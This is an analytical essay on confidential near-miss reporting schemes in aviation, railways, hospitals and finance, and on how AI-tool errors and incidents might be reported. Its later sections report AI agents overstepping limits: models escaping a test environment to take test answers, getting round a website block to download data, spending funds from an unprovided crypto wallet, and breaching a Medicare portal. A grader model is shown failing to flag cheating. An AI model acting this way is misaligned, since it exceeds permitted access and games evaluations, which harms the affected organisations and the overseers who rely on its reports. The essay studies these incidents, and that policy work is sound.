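Supervisors have published more about how financial firms use AI than about how often it goes wrong. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, reported that authorities were at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked data and common definitions. It had earlier published a standard format for reporting operational incidents. If supervisors adopt it, they could pool reports from different countries, but they would still need a consistent way to mark which incidents involved AI.

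In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and monitor the tools after introducing them. A firm needs an inventory to tell which tools have produced no error reports, although the inventory does not itself record errors. FINRA's 2026 oversight report warns brokers about invented output and agents that act beyond their authority. It found that firms used generative AI most for summarising documents and extracting information from them, where omissions are hard to notice.

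British firms may struggle to explain an error even when they find one. In a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. The FCA also reports that third parties have recently been the leading root cause of incidents at firms. From March 2027, banks and many larger firms will have to give regulators a register of their material suppliers, which could reveal that a dozen firms depend on the same AI company. The register may still omit the supplier of a tool that drafts letters, because the tool may not be considered material.

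The most specific numbers come from Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that sells compliance software to banks. It asked US bankers which part of handling an AI failure their institution was least prepared for. Reporting the failure to regulators came first, with 37.83%, and another 34.35% chose procedures for shutting a model down. These are about 87 and 79 of the 230 respondents reported by Crosman (2026) in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. That headline overstates the result by adding the two groups together and treating "least prepared" as "lacks", when even a well-prepared bank would have had to name its weakest point. The bankers seem worried about the right thing, since 34.21% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safeguards, more than chose misaligned incentives.

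Banks are also unsure where AI belongs in their records. Osborn (2026), in *Op Risk Benchmarking*, describes a study, with the highest participation to date, in which banks were rushing to fit AI into their operational risk frameworks. Until they settle on categories, a bank's count of AI incidents will depend partly on who files them.

No regulator mentioned here appears to have measured what share of AI errors financial firms record. The bankers' survey doesn't provide this figure because it covered readiness instead. Researchers could obtain it with the method Westbrook and colleagues used for prescribing errors. A bank could do this more cheaply than a hospital by comparing a sample of AI-drafted letters with the versions it sent, then checking whether any system had recorded the serious corrections.

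In April, the US agencies said they planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, which would impose no new rules (*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, The Financial Express). Six people familiar with the matter told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) that by October regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Asking banks how many overrides and corrected outputs they record would be more useful than asking again how many of them use AI.

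### Does finance have anything like ASRS?

Finance seems to have no close counterpart to ASRS, which lets individuals admit mistakes in confidence to a body that cannot punish them. Several of its arrangements resemble parts of ASRS, but most of them protect the firm.

Self-reporting credit is the closest equivalent to aviation's limited immunity. Since 2001 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has said that it may reduce or waive penalties for a company that polices itself, reports its violations promptly, remedies the damage and cooperates. The remedies it looks for include dismissing or disciplining the wrongdoers. A pilot who reports to NASA protects herself, but if an employee tells her firm about a mistake, the firm may report it and discipline her. The SEC can also reward individuals who cooperate, but that mostly helps people who assist an investigation.

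The SEC's whistleblower program protects employees who report violations. They can report anonymously through a lawyer, and the law forbids employers from retaliating. If their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. But the adviser who corrected the letter has no violation to report, so there will be no sanction from which the SEC could pay her.

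Shared loss databases come closest to ASRS in how they use information. Banks founded the best-known one, ORX, in 2002. Members send it details of their operational losses of €20,000 or more and receive pooled data with the banks' names removed, so a bank can learn about a rare kind of loss before suffering it. Unlike ASRS, though, ORX gets its reports from a bank's risk department and not from the person who made the mistake, and its threshold excludes all three of the invented events. Banks also warn each other about cyberattacks through FS-ISAC, an industry group that lets members share threats anonymously. Members could use it to send a quick warning about a faulty AI product, but here too the firm decides whether to send one.

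US law protects bank employees who file one kind of confidential report. Banks must tell the government about transactions that may involve money laundering or other crimes, and neither the bank nor the employee who files the report can be sued for it. The bank may not tell the customer that the report exists. These reports describe a customer's suspected crime, however, rather than a mistake by the employee who files them.

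Admitting a mistake can harm someone's career in finance even when their employer is sympathetic. If a UK firm disciplines someone for breaching the FCA's conduct rules, it must tell the regulator, and it generally has to disclose the breach in references to other financial employers for six years. An FCA principle also requires most firms to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. So a bank that promises not to punish honest mistakes with AI tools still can't guarantee that the FCA won't hear about them.

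## Does confidential reporting make work safer?

Hospitals, railways and armed forces have copied aviation's reporting scheme, but few researchers have measured whether such schemes prevent accidents. The best evidence comes from US railways, where derailments fell at all four sites that piloted confidential reporting, though only one site clearly did better than a comparison site without it. In a doctoral thesis on near misses, Woodier found no evidence that learning from them had made patients safer, and only limited evidence of a benefit in other industries. None of the evaluations below concerned AI tools.

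### Do near misses and accidents share causes?

Anyone who collects near misses to prevent accidents assumes that the two have the same causes. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of 330 similar accidents to the same worker, 300 will cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a pyramid and reasoned that reducing the number of no-injury accidents at the base would also reduce the number of major injuries at the tip.

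The ratio varies with the data and the hazard. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his records have not survived. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of damage and 600 harmless incidents for each serious injury. Tripping on a stair is also far less likely to injure someone than touching a high-voltage cable.

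Assuming that one pyramid applies to all hazards can be dangerous. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel concluded that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Preventing slips and cut fingers does not stop an operator from overfilling a tower with flammable liquid.

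There is some support for a weaker claim, that near misses and accidents *of the same kind* often share causes. The United and TWA crews misread the same clearance on the same approach to Dulles, but only one plane hit the mountain. In 2004 Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested the claim on British railway incidents. They sorted the causes into 21 types, and only three differed significantly in frequency among near misses, incidents with damage, and incidents with injuries or deaths. This support is qualified because a small sample can hide real differences.

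A near miss can give people false confidence in their safeguards. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports risk analysts' warning that airlines may take an averted collision as proof that their safeguards work and stop looking for improvements.

### Derailments on US railways

American railway workers have an unusual reason to keep quiet. Under a 1908 law, an injured worker can win compensation only by proving that the railway was negligent. The amount depends on the worker's share of the blame, so each side gains by blaming the other.

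The Federal Railroad Administration, the US railway regulator, set up the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) to get around this. A worker reports to an outside body, now NASA, which removes identifying details from the report and sends it to a team at the worker's railway. The team, made up of managers, union members and federal inspectors, looks for causes and recommends fixes. C3RS therefore has an independent receiver, like ASRS, and draws on local knowledge, like an airline's own scheme. Workers who report are also protected from discipline under agreed conditions.

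The most thorough evaluation of any such scheme is *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019). It followed four pilot sites, two on freight railways and two on passenger railways, for five years each. The table shows how derailments changed.

| Site | Measure | Before, or when use was low | After, or when use was high | Change | Change at comparison site |
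|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments due to human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9% (not significant) |
| 2 | Derailments caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No comparison |
| 3 | Derailments in the yard, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% (not significant) | No comparison |
| 4 | All derailments, per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | −40% |

Derailments fell more at Site 4 than at Sites 2 and 3, but they fell even further on the parts of Site 4's railway without C3RS, so Ranney and colleagues concluded that the scheme had no effect at Site 4. Sites 2 and 3 could also have benefited from a similar general improvement.

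Site 1 provides the strongest evidence, because its comparison site did not improve and because Site 1's rate fell after changes meant to prevent derailments, such as a camera in the yard and reflective markers that made switch positions easier to see. But Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's rate, so it had more room to improve, and some of the fall may have been a return to normal after a few bad years.

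Workers at Site 2 could explain how reporting prevented derailments. A train can damage a switch by running through it when it is set the wrong way. Crews who feared punishment had sometimes tried to repair the switch themselves without telling anyone, and if they did it badly, the next train derailed. Once crews were protected from punishment, they told managers, who had the switch repaired immediately. The review team also tried to stop trains from running through wrongly set switches, but was unsure whether this worked because trains kept doing it. The benefit seems to have come mostly from prompt repairs and little from the analysis of causes.

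Injuries at Site 2 were 18% lower in the years when the railway was carrying out relevant fixes. When many members of the review team left at once, the fixes slowed for over a year and injuries returned to their old level. This pattern is better evidence than a single drop in injuries after the scheme began would be, although railway staff helped choose which fixes counted as relevant.

Other apparent successes are weaker evidence that work became safer. Disciplinary hearings at Site 3 fell by 39%, which saved an estimated $890,000, but a scheme that waives discipline will reduce hearings even if nobody works more safely. Workers at all four sites thought their supervisors had become fairer, so an employer that relied on a staff survey would have judged even Site 4 a success.

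Site 4 also received more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site. Some of its reporters seemed to care more about protection from discipline than about describing what had happened, and the site made fewer fixes. Four sites are too few to be sure that this explains the result, but a high reporting rate did not guarantee a safer railway.

Both freight railways later left C3RS. Derailments had fallen at one of them, but the parties could not agree on how to run the scheme.

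### What happened when C3RS grew

By August 2022, 23 railways had joined C3RS, according to the GAO, which audits US government programmes. A later evaluation, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), found weaker evidence that the scheme worked. It compared accidents per million train miles on railways inside and outside the scheme. Members had lower rates in some cases but not consistently over time, and the comparison did not adjust for other differences between the two groups.

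The evaluators also had trouble finding out what the reports had changed, because only one of the railways they studied formally tracked its fixes and their results. They did classify 232 fixes that railways had listed. About 44% were administrative or organisational, such as a revised procedure, and 16% were engineering changes. The most common type of fix was a written communication, at 20%. A memo is cheap and quick to issue, but it depends on people remembering it, while a reflective marker can still alert someone who has forgotten.

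Reports to C3RS fell by 64% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic cut train services. By May 2024 they had not returned to their 2018 peak, even though more railways had joined. A large railway has since tried C3RS again, but the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examined how the railway ran the pilot, not whether the pilot reduced accidents.

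### A hospital scheme built around feedback

Hospitals have collected incident reports since the 1960s, but seldom in a way that would let anyone measure the effect. A group at a large Los Angeles hospital designed the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop to fix several familiar faults at once, including vague reports and a lack of replies. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, describe how it works on one nursing unit:

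1. Nurses suggest medication problems that worry them, and the unit's leaders choose one "target event".
2. Nurses take a short online course in writing useful reports, which teaches them to describe what contributed to the event, such as equipment, workload or layout.
3. For three months, staff remind nurses to report that event, especially near misses.
4. Investigators read the reports and interview nurses for 10 to 15 minutes each.
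5. The unit's leaders agree on a plan to reduce the problem, and the nurses hear what the investigators found and what will change.

The SAFE Loop deliberately covers fewer problems in more detail. A hospital may receive thousands of reports a year, many of them about similar, low-risk events, and Seferian and colleagues cite research in which only 32% to 65% of reports revealed anything useful about underlying causes. Twenty detailed accounts of one problem may be more useful than 200 one-line reports on many different problems.

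So far the published evidence shows only that the idea is practical. Seferian and colleagues tried it on three units, where nurses liked it and had time to take part. When they wrote, a trial that randomly assigned 20 units to the SAFE Loop or to usual practice was still running. In *Conducting a Cluster RCT on Medication Safety in Nursing Units*, Nuckols, Seferian and colleagues (2021) planned to compare nurses' attitudes, the number and quality of reports, and the rate of medication events. The rate of medication events matters most, because the SAFE Loop trains and reminds nurses to report and could easily produce more and better reports without making patients safer.

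Near-miss reporting has also shown some promise in small clinics. Crane, Sloane and colleagues set up anonymous reporting in seven American primary care practices, whose leaders used the reports to change policies and procedures. Leaders had to support the scheme, remind staff about it and offer incentives. The changes do not establish that fewer patients came to harm.

### Do just culture programmes improve results?

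Edwards (2018), in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety*, surveyed 270 US hospitals and found that adopting just culture had not improved how staff rated their hospital's response to error. Adoption also had no association with the hospital's quality ratings. The vast majority of the hospitals said they had adopted just culture, and most US hospitals that have reviewed their own record on it think well of it. Edwards concluded that just culture was not enough to rid hospitals of blame.

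This is strong evidence against the belief that announcing a policy changes much. It is weaker evidence against just culture itself, since a hospital can adopt the name without the practice. Barger's *Gap Assessment of Hospitals' Adoption of the Just Culture Principles* reports that many hospitals suspected they had overstated their progress when a Pennsylvania project set out to compare their commitments with their written policies and their actual treatment of staff. If nearly every hospital claims to have adopted just culture, researchers also have few non-adopters to compare them with.

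Individual hospital groups have reported better results. AHRQ's *Webcast* (2016) presented one whose just culture work was followed by higher scores for a non-punitive response to error. Agencies naturally choose successes as teaching examples, so this case doesn't show that scores usually rise after such work.

### Mersey Care

From 2016, Mersey Care, a mental health and community care provider in north-west England, replaced much of its disciplinary system with one based on Dekker's restorative approach. It stopped suspending staff during investigations unless there was evidence of a threat, removed judgmental language from its policies and trained staff as ambassadors for the new approach.

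Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, in *Restorative Just Culture*, found that disciplinary and suspension cases in two divisions of the trust fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by 7% to 18% a year, and requests for staff counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378. According to the trust's own account, published by NHS England (2019), disciplinary investigations fell by 54% over two years while its workforce more than doubled. By 2020, investigations had fallen by 85% and suspensions by 95%, according to Northumbria University's *Transformative learning programme to improve workplace wellbeing and cut business costs* (2020), which announced a course the university and the trust were selling together.

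Staff probably did have less to fear, but the programme included a freeze on suspensions, so the fall in suspensions mainly shows that managers carried out the freeze. Kaur and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that the number of incidents had stayed about the same, and so took the rise in reports as a sign of trust. They had no comparison trust and interviewed mostly managers. Kaur's co-authors included Dekker and two of the trust's staff.

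The financial estimate is also uncertain. Kaur and colleagues identified about £5 million in savings that coincided with the programme and assumed that half of it, £2.5 million, came from the new culture. Most of the savings were in salaries. After adjustment for inflation and acquisitions, the salary bill fell from £157 million to £143 million in one year, then rose back to £154 million the next.

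None of this measures harm to patients. An employer could reasonably copy Mersey Care because it treated staff more decently, and hope for safer care as well, but the study doesn't show that safer care would follow.

### Copies of ASRS that stayed small

In 2000 the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals, arranged for NASA to build it a Patient Safety Reporting System modelled on ASRS. The system always received far fewer reports than ASRS, and NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* lists only the agency's aviation and railway reporting schemes.

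The veterans' hospitals probably had less need than airlines for an outside body to receive reports. Their own reporting system already had legally protected records, and the people who read the reports could visit the ward and change something, while NASA could only pass on a warning. Pilots also have a personal reason to write to NASA, since a report can spare them a suspension. The veterans' department could not offer its doctors and nurses the same protection, because state boards issue their licences.

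Other schemes have closed or shrunk. The Railway Association of Canada's *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries* (2023) mentions PREVENT, a former confidential hotline for railway workers. US Air Force crews who fly transport and refuelling aircraft sent 688 reports to a scheme like the airlines' ASAPs in the 2024 financial year. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) projected 543 for the following year.

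Small schemes also cost more per report. NASA expects up to about 126,000 aviation reports and 4,000 railway reports a year, and puts the contract cost of processing them at about $3 million for each scheme, or roughly $24 per aviation report and $750 per railway report. About 85% of the aviation reports now arrive electronically from airlines' own schemes, an advantage that a new scheme in another industry would lack.

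### What separates working schemes from idle ones

The US Department of Defense wanted to know how to get more from its near-miss systems. For a review published in October 2025, researchers at CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, spoke to 13 experts from civilian industries, including healthcare, construction and food service, and six experts on military systems, which covered hazards such as bird strikes, cranes and faulty airdrops. They compared the information that civilian and military systems record. CNA's task covered collecting reports, analysing them and changing training as a result. Collecting reports does not make work safer unless the later steps follow.

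Metro-North, a commuter railway in the New York area, shows how much work the later steps take. It was the only railway in the evaluation by Multer and colleagues that formally tracked its fixes. It created a management post to run C3RS and placed it in the operations department, close to the people who could change how trains ran. When a report has too little detail and the employee is already known, the manager can invite that person to a confidential interview in which union members ask the questions. A one-sentence report has grown into a full risk analysis this way. Metro-North also put de-identified data from the reports on a page that any employee could open because, the manager explained, for a long time "people really never saw anything coming out of C3RS".

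The Canadian railway association likewise recommends a simple form and more trust between workers and managers. This is sensible, but Site 4 had plenty of willing reporters, and its weakness was in what happened after they reported.

### The case against collecting more reports

In 2015 Carl Macrae, who had studied how airlines investigate incidents, argued that healthcare had copied the wrong part of aviation's system, collecting too many reports and investigating too few. Woodward (2026), in *Myths related to incident reporting*, builds on Macrae's view that a report can only be a brief trigger for further inquiry. She describes how British hospitals learned that more reports meant a better safety culture and began to pursue the number for its own sake. Some aim for the middle of the league table, where regulators are least likely to look. Staff also use reports as a threat, telling a colleague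 "I will datix you" (Datix is a common brand of reporting software).

This is consistent with Edmondson's finding that better-led nursing units revealed more errors. Openness can produce a high count of reports, but once managers make the count a target, staff can raise it by filing trivial ones.

Woodward also argues that reporting directs money to whatever is easy to report. Nurses file most reports, and falls are easier to recognise than a late diagnosis, so a hospital may set up a project on falls while a less visible danger gets few reports and no funding. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* adds that many reports only remind an organisation of hazards it already understands but finds hard to avoid, and that the money spent on reporting might do more good if spent directly on safety improvements.

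Supporters of reporting can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the problem is what hospitals do with the reports. The evidence fits that argument fairly well. The railway site with the most reports and the fewest fixes saw no benefit, while Site 2 benefited when somebody repaired the switch. The federal investigators who examined harm in US hospitals found that even harmful events often went uninvestigated.

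But the reply can become an excuse if supporters credit every success to reporting and blame every failure on poor follow-up, because then no result could count against reporting. They should say beforehand what good follow-up requires and then measure harm, as the SAFE Loop trial was designed to do. They should also accept that if a scheme works only with a dedicated manager and expert investigators, a small clinic may be unable to run it, or may benefit more from a second pharmacist.

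### Which results carry over to AI-assisted work?

The lesson of the damaged switch probably carries over best. If a doctor deletes a false warfarin entry and tells nobody, the next patient faces the same fault, just as the next train does when a crew patches a switch and drives on without reporting it. But a railway can repair its own switch that day, whereas a clinic usually depends on the scribe's maker for a fix, so the derailment figures may overstate what a clinic could achieve alone.

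The findings on just culture should also apply to AI-assisted work, since they concern how managers treat people, whatever tools those people use. A hospital that adds a paragraph about AI to its just culture policy should not expect much to change. It also should not count on a large number of reports about AI to make patients safer if nobody has time to read them.

The assumption of common causes is strongest for errors of the same kind. A wrong drug that a doctor deletes and one that a doctor overlooks may come from exactly the same fault. But people catch some kinds of AI error much more often than others. Suppose a tool adds 100 unsupported statements to discharge documents and wrongly expands 100 abbreviations. At the catch rates in the discharge trial, staff would catch 82 of the statements and 27 of the abbreviations, so most near-miss reports would be about statements. But 73 wrong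 abbreviations would get through, and only 18 statements. A hospital that set its priorities by counting near misses would start with the statements, which are the smaller danger.

Fixes to AI tools may not last as long, either. A reflective marker stays on its switch for years, but an update can bring back a fault that an AI scribe's maker corrected three months earlier. An update could also spoil a three-month SAFE Loop study by changing the tool halfway through, so investigators would need to know the date of any update.

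One close parallel to automation bias comes from the railways. Many American trains have positive train control, which can stop a train automatically if the driver fails to. NASA has used C3RS reports to warn railways about crews who rely on it too much, and has added questions about it to its follow-up calls. Confidential reports can evidently reveal that people have begun to rely on a machine, but issuing a warning is not evidence that they then relied on it less.

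## Who should collect reports about AI tools from many organisations?

Suppose an AI scribe confuses two similar drug names in one note out of 50,000. A clinic that produces 10,000 notes a year will have this error about once every five years. If its doctors catch 80% of such errors and report 5% of the ones they catch, the clinic will receive a report of the fault about once every 125 years. A thousand such clinics using the same scribe would together send eight reports a year, and an analyst who had all eight could find the fault.

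The fault may also lie in a language model that the scribe's maker rents from another company. A legal research tool and a bank's letter-drafting tool could run on the same model and make related mistakes, but the scribe's maker would not hear about those mistakes from the lawyers or bankers. Wei and Heim think products that draw on several developers' models may become more common, which would make shared faults harder to trace.

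Complaints about AI tools naturally go to their makers. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. But a maker has little reason to tell one clinic what others have found, and even less reason to tell a clinic that is considering buying the tool.

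### Why public databases hold few near misses

Several public databases already collect AI incidents from many organisations. The best known are the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which take submissions from anyone, and an OECD monitor, which searches the web for news stories. All three depend heavily on press coverage, which near misses seldom get. The cases that ChatGPT invented for the Avianca lawsuit became news because lawyers put them in a court filing, and journalists would have had nothing to report if the lawyers had deleted them before filing.

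In *Message Incoming*, a 2024 proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues write that the incidents reported in the media are probably a small fraction of the total. They consider these databases better suited to holding developers publicly accountable than to government analysis.

People will not necessarily report near misses to a database that accepts them. The doctor who deleted the warfarin line could report the near miss to the AI Incident Database, but would get no protection and probably no fix. Wei and Heim note that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, and that neither industry nor government has committed to it. They contrast it with an American database of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, engineers and private collections. State, federal and industry engineers wrote that database's guidelines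 together.

Outside researchers who test AI products have a newer option. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, a working demo for reporting flaws and incidents. Its designers tried out their ideas with hundreds of testers at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Researchers who deliberately provoke a fault can describe it precisely, but their tests cannot show how often it occurs in a busy clinic or whether anyone there notices it.

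### Proposals for something like ASRS

In 2023 Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, called for a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting AI near misses, modelled on aviation's. People who develop, design and deploy AI systems would submit the reports. Shrishak argued that an account of how somebody stopped a serious incident might help prevent harm, which cataloguing harm from news stories does not do.

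Croxton and colleagues propose that the US Congress set up a voluntary reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. Companies, researchers and the public could report, and could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The hub would use the OECD's definitions, so it would accept "AI hazards", which include near misses. Robusto describes the same hub in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and argues that a legal guarantee of confidentiality would set it apart from the existing databases.

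Croxton and colleagues suggest that the hub's staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both bring cases against companies. That would undermine the comparison with NASA. They also say the government should take steps to minimise retribution against organisations that come forward, but the FAA made a similar promise in 1975, and pilots still hesitated to report until NASA took over collecting the reports.

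The most recent proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), comes from industry. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and taken test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Six days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which published a draft of SAFE on 4 August. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits the draft to contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance had more than 120 members by then, including BlackRock and Visa, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined.

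Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal that would require members to report any case in which an AI system entered another organisation's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it lacked permission. Members would also have to report certain near misses. A member would still have to report even if it said it had thought the target was a simulation. It would warn the affected organisation as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days.

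| Scheme | Who receives reports | Who reports | Protection | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | Individuals who work in aviation | Limited immunity; NASA keeps no names | A de-identified database and a newsletter |
| Proposed US hub | Probably NIST | Companies, researchers, employees and the public | Only hub staff know the reporter; a ban on retaliation against employees | A less detailed version than contributors and the government see |
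| SAFE (draft) | An exchange built around its members, with governments as observers | Member organisations | Confidential reports, but no legal protection | Members' preliminary reports, where appropriate, and general recommendations |

SAFE's backers say they modelled it on NASA's ASRS, but it looks more like accident investigation. ASRS analysts work from what the reporter tells them, and ASRS hands accidents over to the NTSB. The Linux Foundation, however, describes ASRS as analysing flight accidents, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that it can use data from an aircraft's flight recorder, comparing the recorder to the software that logs what an AI agent does. The confusion matters because a log can show that a doctor deleted a drug from a draft, but not that the patient had been talking about his mother.

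TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) raises a related worry about the nine kinds of evidence that members would have to keep, such as prompts and records of the tools an agent used. It argues that such a list also determines which events an institution can see. SAFE would probably miss the warfarin line, since nobody broke into anything and the doctor is not a member organisation.

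Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, wrote CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* after reading the draft. He had once reported himself to ASRS after entering a corner of a busy airport's controlled airspace. Another radio call had drowned out the part of an instruction that told him to stay clear. He approves of SAFE but wants a public, non-commercial body like NASA to receive the reports. He also wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to become public by default, because otherwise developers outside the membership will repeat mistakes that members already understand.

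The Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). That month, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Until an outside body collects reports, AI companies decide for themselves what to reveal. OpenAI has published more than a dozen cases of its agents misbehaving. Most happened in training and testing, so they are not near misses in AI-assisted work, but they show how far a company-run reporting channel can be trusted.

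Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases on the company's disclosure page by 16 October. In one, a government website blocked a model's request for hospital data, and the model got around the block and downloaded 24 years of figures. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. A second AI model grading the work marked some of the resulting answers correct and did not consistently flag how the first had got them. In another case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent some of the funds, reasoning that they were "effectively abandoned".

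Only OpenAI could have supplied these details. The website's owner might have noticed odd traffic but could not have seen the model's reasoning or the grader's lapse. The lapse is probably the most useful detail for other developers, because a grader that rewards cheating can teach a model to cheat. OpenAI also described its fixes, which included cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation.

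OpenAI also did not name the government website in its disclosures. Most of the cases date from May or June, but the count does not show whether agents behaved worse in those months or OpenAI searched them more thoroughly. The company also chose which cases to publish. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI replied that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). It published six more cases that month and introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

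The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows where delays in reporting occur. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws largely on the Guardian's reporting, gives the dates. An OpenAI model got into the portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out in mid-August, while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it sent five paragraphs to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The Australian agency told the country's cyber-intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

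The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. But about eight of the twelve weeks passed before OpenAI knew. A deadline like SAFE's, which would presumably run from discovery, could have saved most of the last four weeks. Only closer monitoring could have saved the first eight. A named contact at the agency might have saved some of the twelve days after the email arrived.

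The two sides also disagree about what happened. OpenAI says its model reached aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. The prime minister says the model also wrote files to an internal server, which OpenAI's account does not mention. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that investigators were still examining that allegation, and that neither side had evidence of access to patients' records. When only the company involved describes an incident, nobody can notice such a discrepancy.

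### Should a company get immunity for reporting?

ASRS gives limited immunity to people who report unintentional mistakes. The AI proposals would mostly take reports from companies, which will ask for similar protection. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends piloting "safe harbor" arrangements that would protect developers that report early and candidly.

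The argument for immunity is that the company has the evidence and can choose not to look for it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through old logs. A company that expects to be sued over each discovery has a reason not to search. SAFE would make this worse by asking members to preserve a detailed record of every incident without giving them legal protection. TinyFish quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the same record. SAFE's backers told Axios that companies were keen to share anyway, as they already do with cyberattacks. But a company that reports its own agent may be admitting fault, while one that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim.

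OpenAI published its 19 cases without any immunity, which weakens the argument somewhat. It did so under pressure, after outsiders had exposed some of its incidents and while 15 US states were demanding that it preserve evidence about Hugging Face. Fear of exposure can evidently lead a company to disclose incidents too, though perhaps only those it expects to become public.

One argument against giving companies immunity from lawsuits is that injured people may need to sue. If an AI scribe's false entry leads to a bleed, a lawsuit may be the patient's only way to get compensation or to see the scribe's logs. Immunity would also give companies much more protection than the FAA's waiver gives pilots. The waiver covers only penalties that the FAA itself would have imposed and does not apply to accidents, so it does not limit an injured passenger's claims.

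The FAA also gives up less by promising to ignore reports than an AI regulator would. In a comment on the CircleID article, Justin Philip Flores observed that controllers can see what aircraft do whether or not anyone reports it, while the public learned of the recent AI incidents when the companies chose to speak. The FAA can therefore ignore a pilot's report and still act on the radar record. If an AI regulator promised to ignore a company's report, it might have no other evidence to act on. Accascina answered that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists.

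Companies also differ from pilots in intent. A pilot who picks the wrong descent setting does so by accident, but a company that releases an AI scribe knowing that 2% of its drafts contain an error has made a decision. The FAA denies the waiver to anyone with a recent violation on record. A company whose agents run millions of tasks would soon fail that condition, and dropping it would give the company permanent immunity.

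Companies tend to exploit loopholes in rules. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari on US laws that require companies to tell customers about stolen data. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't tell customers even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A company with immunity for "near misses" would be tempted to describe many harmful events as near misses.

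Immunity seems to do the least harm for true near misses, since nobody was hurt and nobody has a claim to lose yet, but it can weaken the claim of someone who is hurt later. Suppose the maker of an AI scribe reports in March that its product has been adding made-up blood thinners to patients' notes, does nothing, and a patient bleeds in June. If the law keeps the March report secret, the patient's lawyer may be unable to prove that the maker knew.

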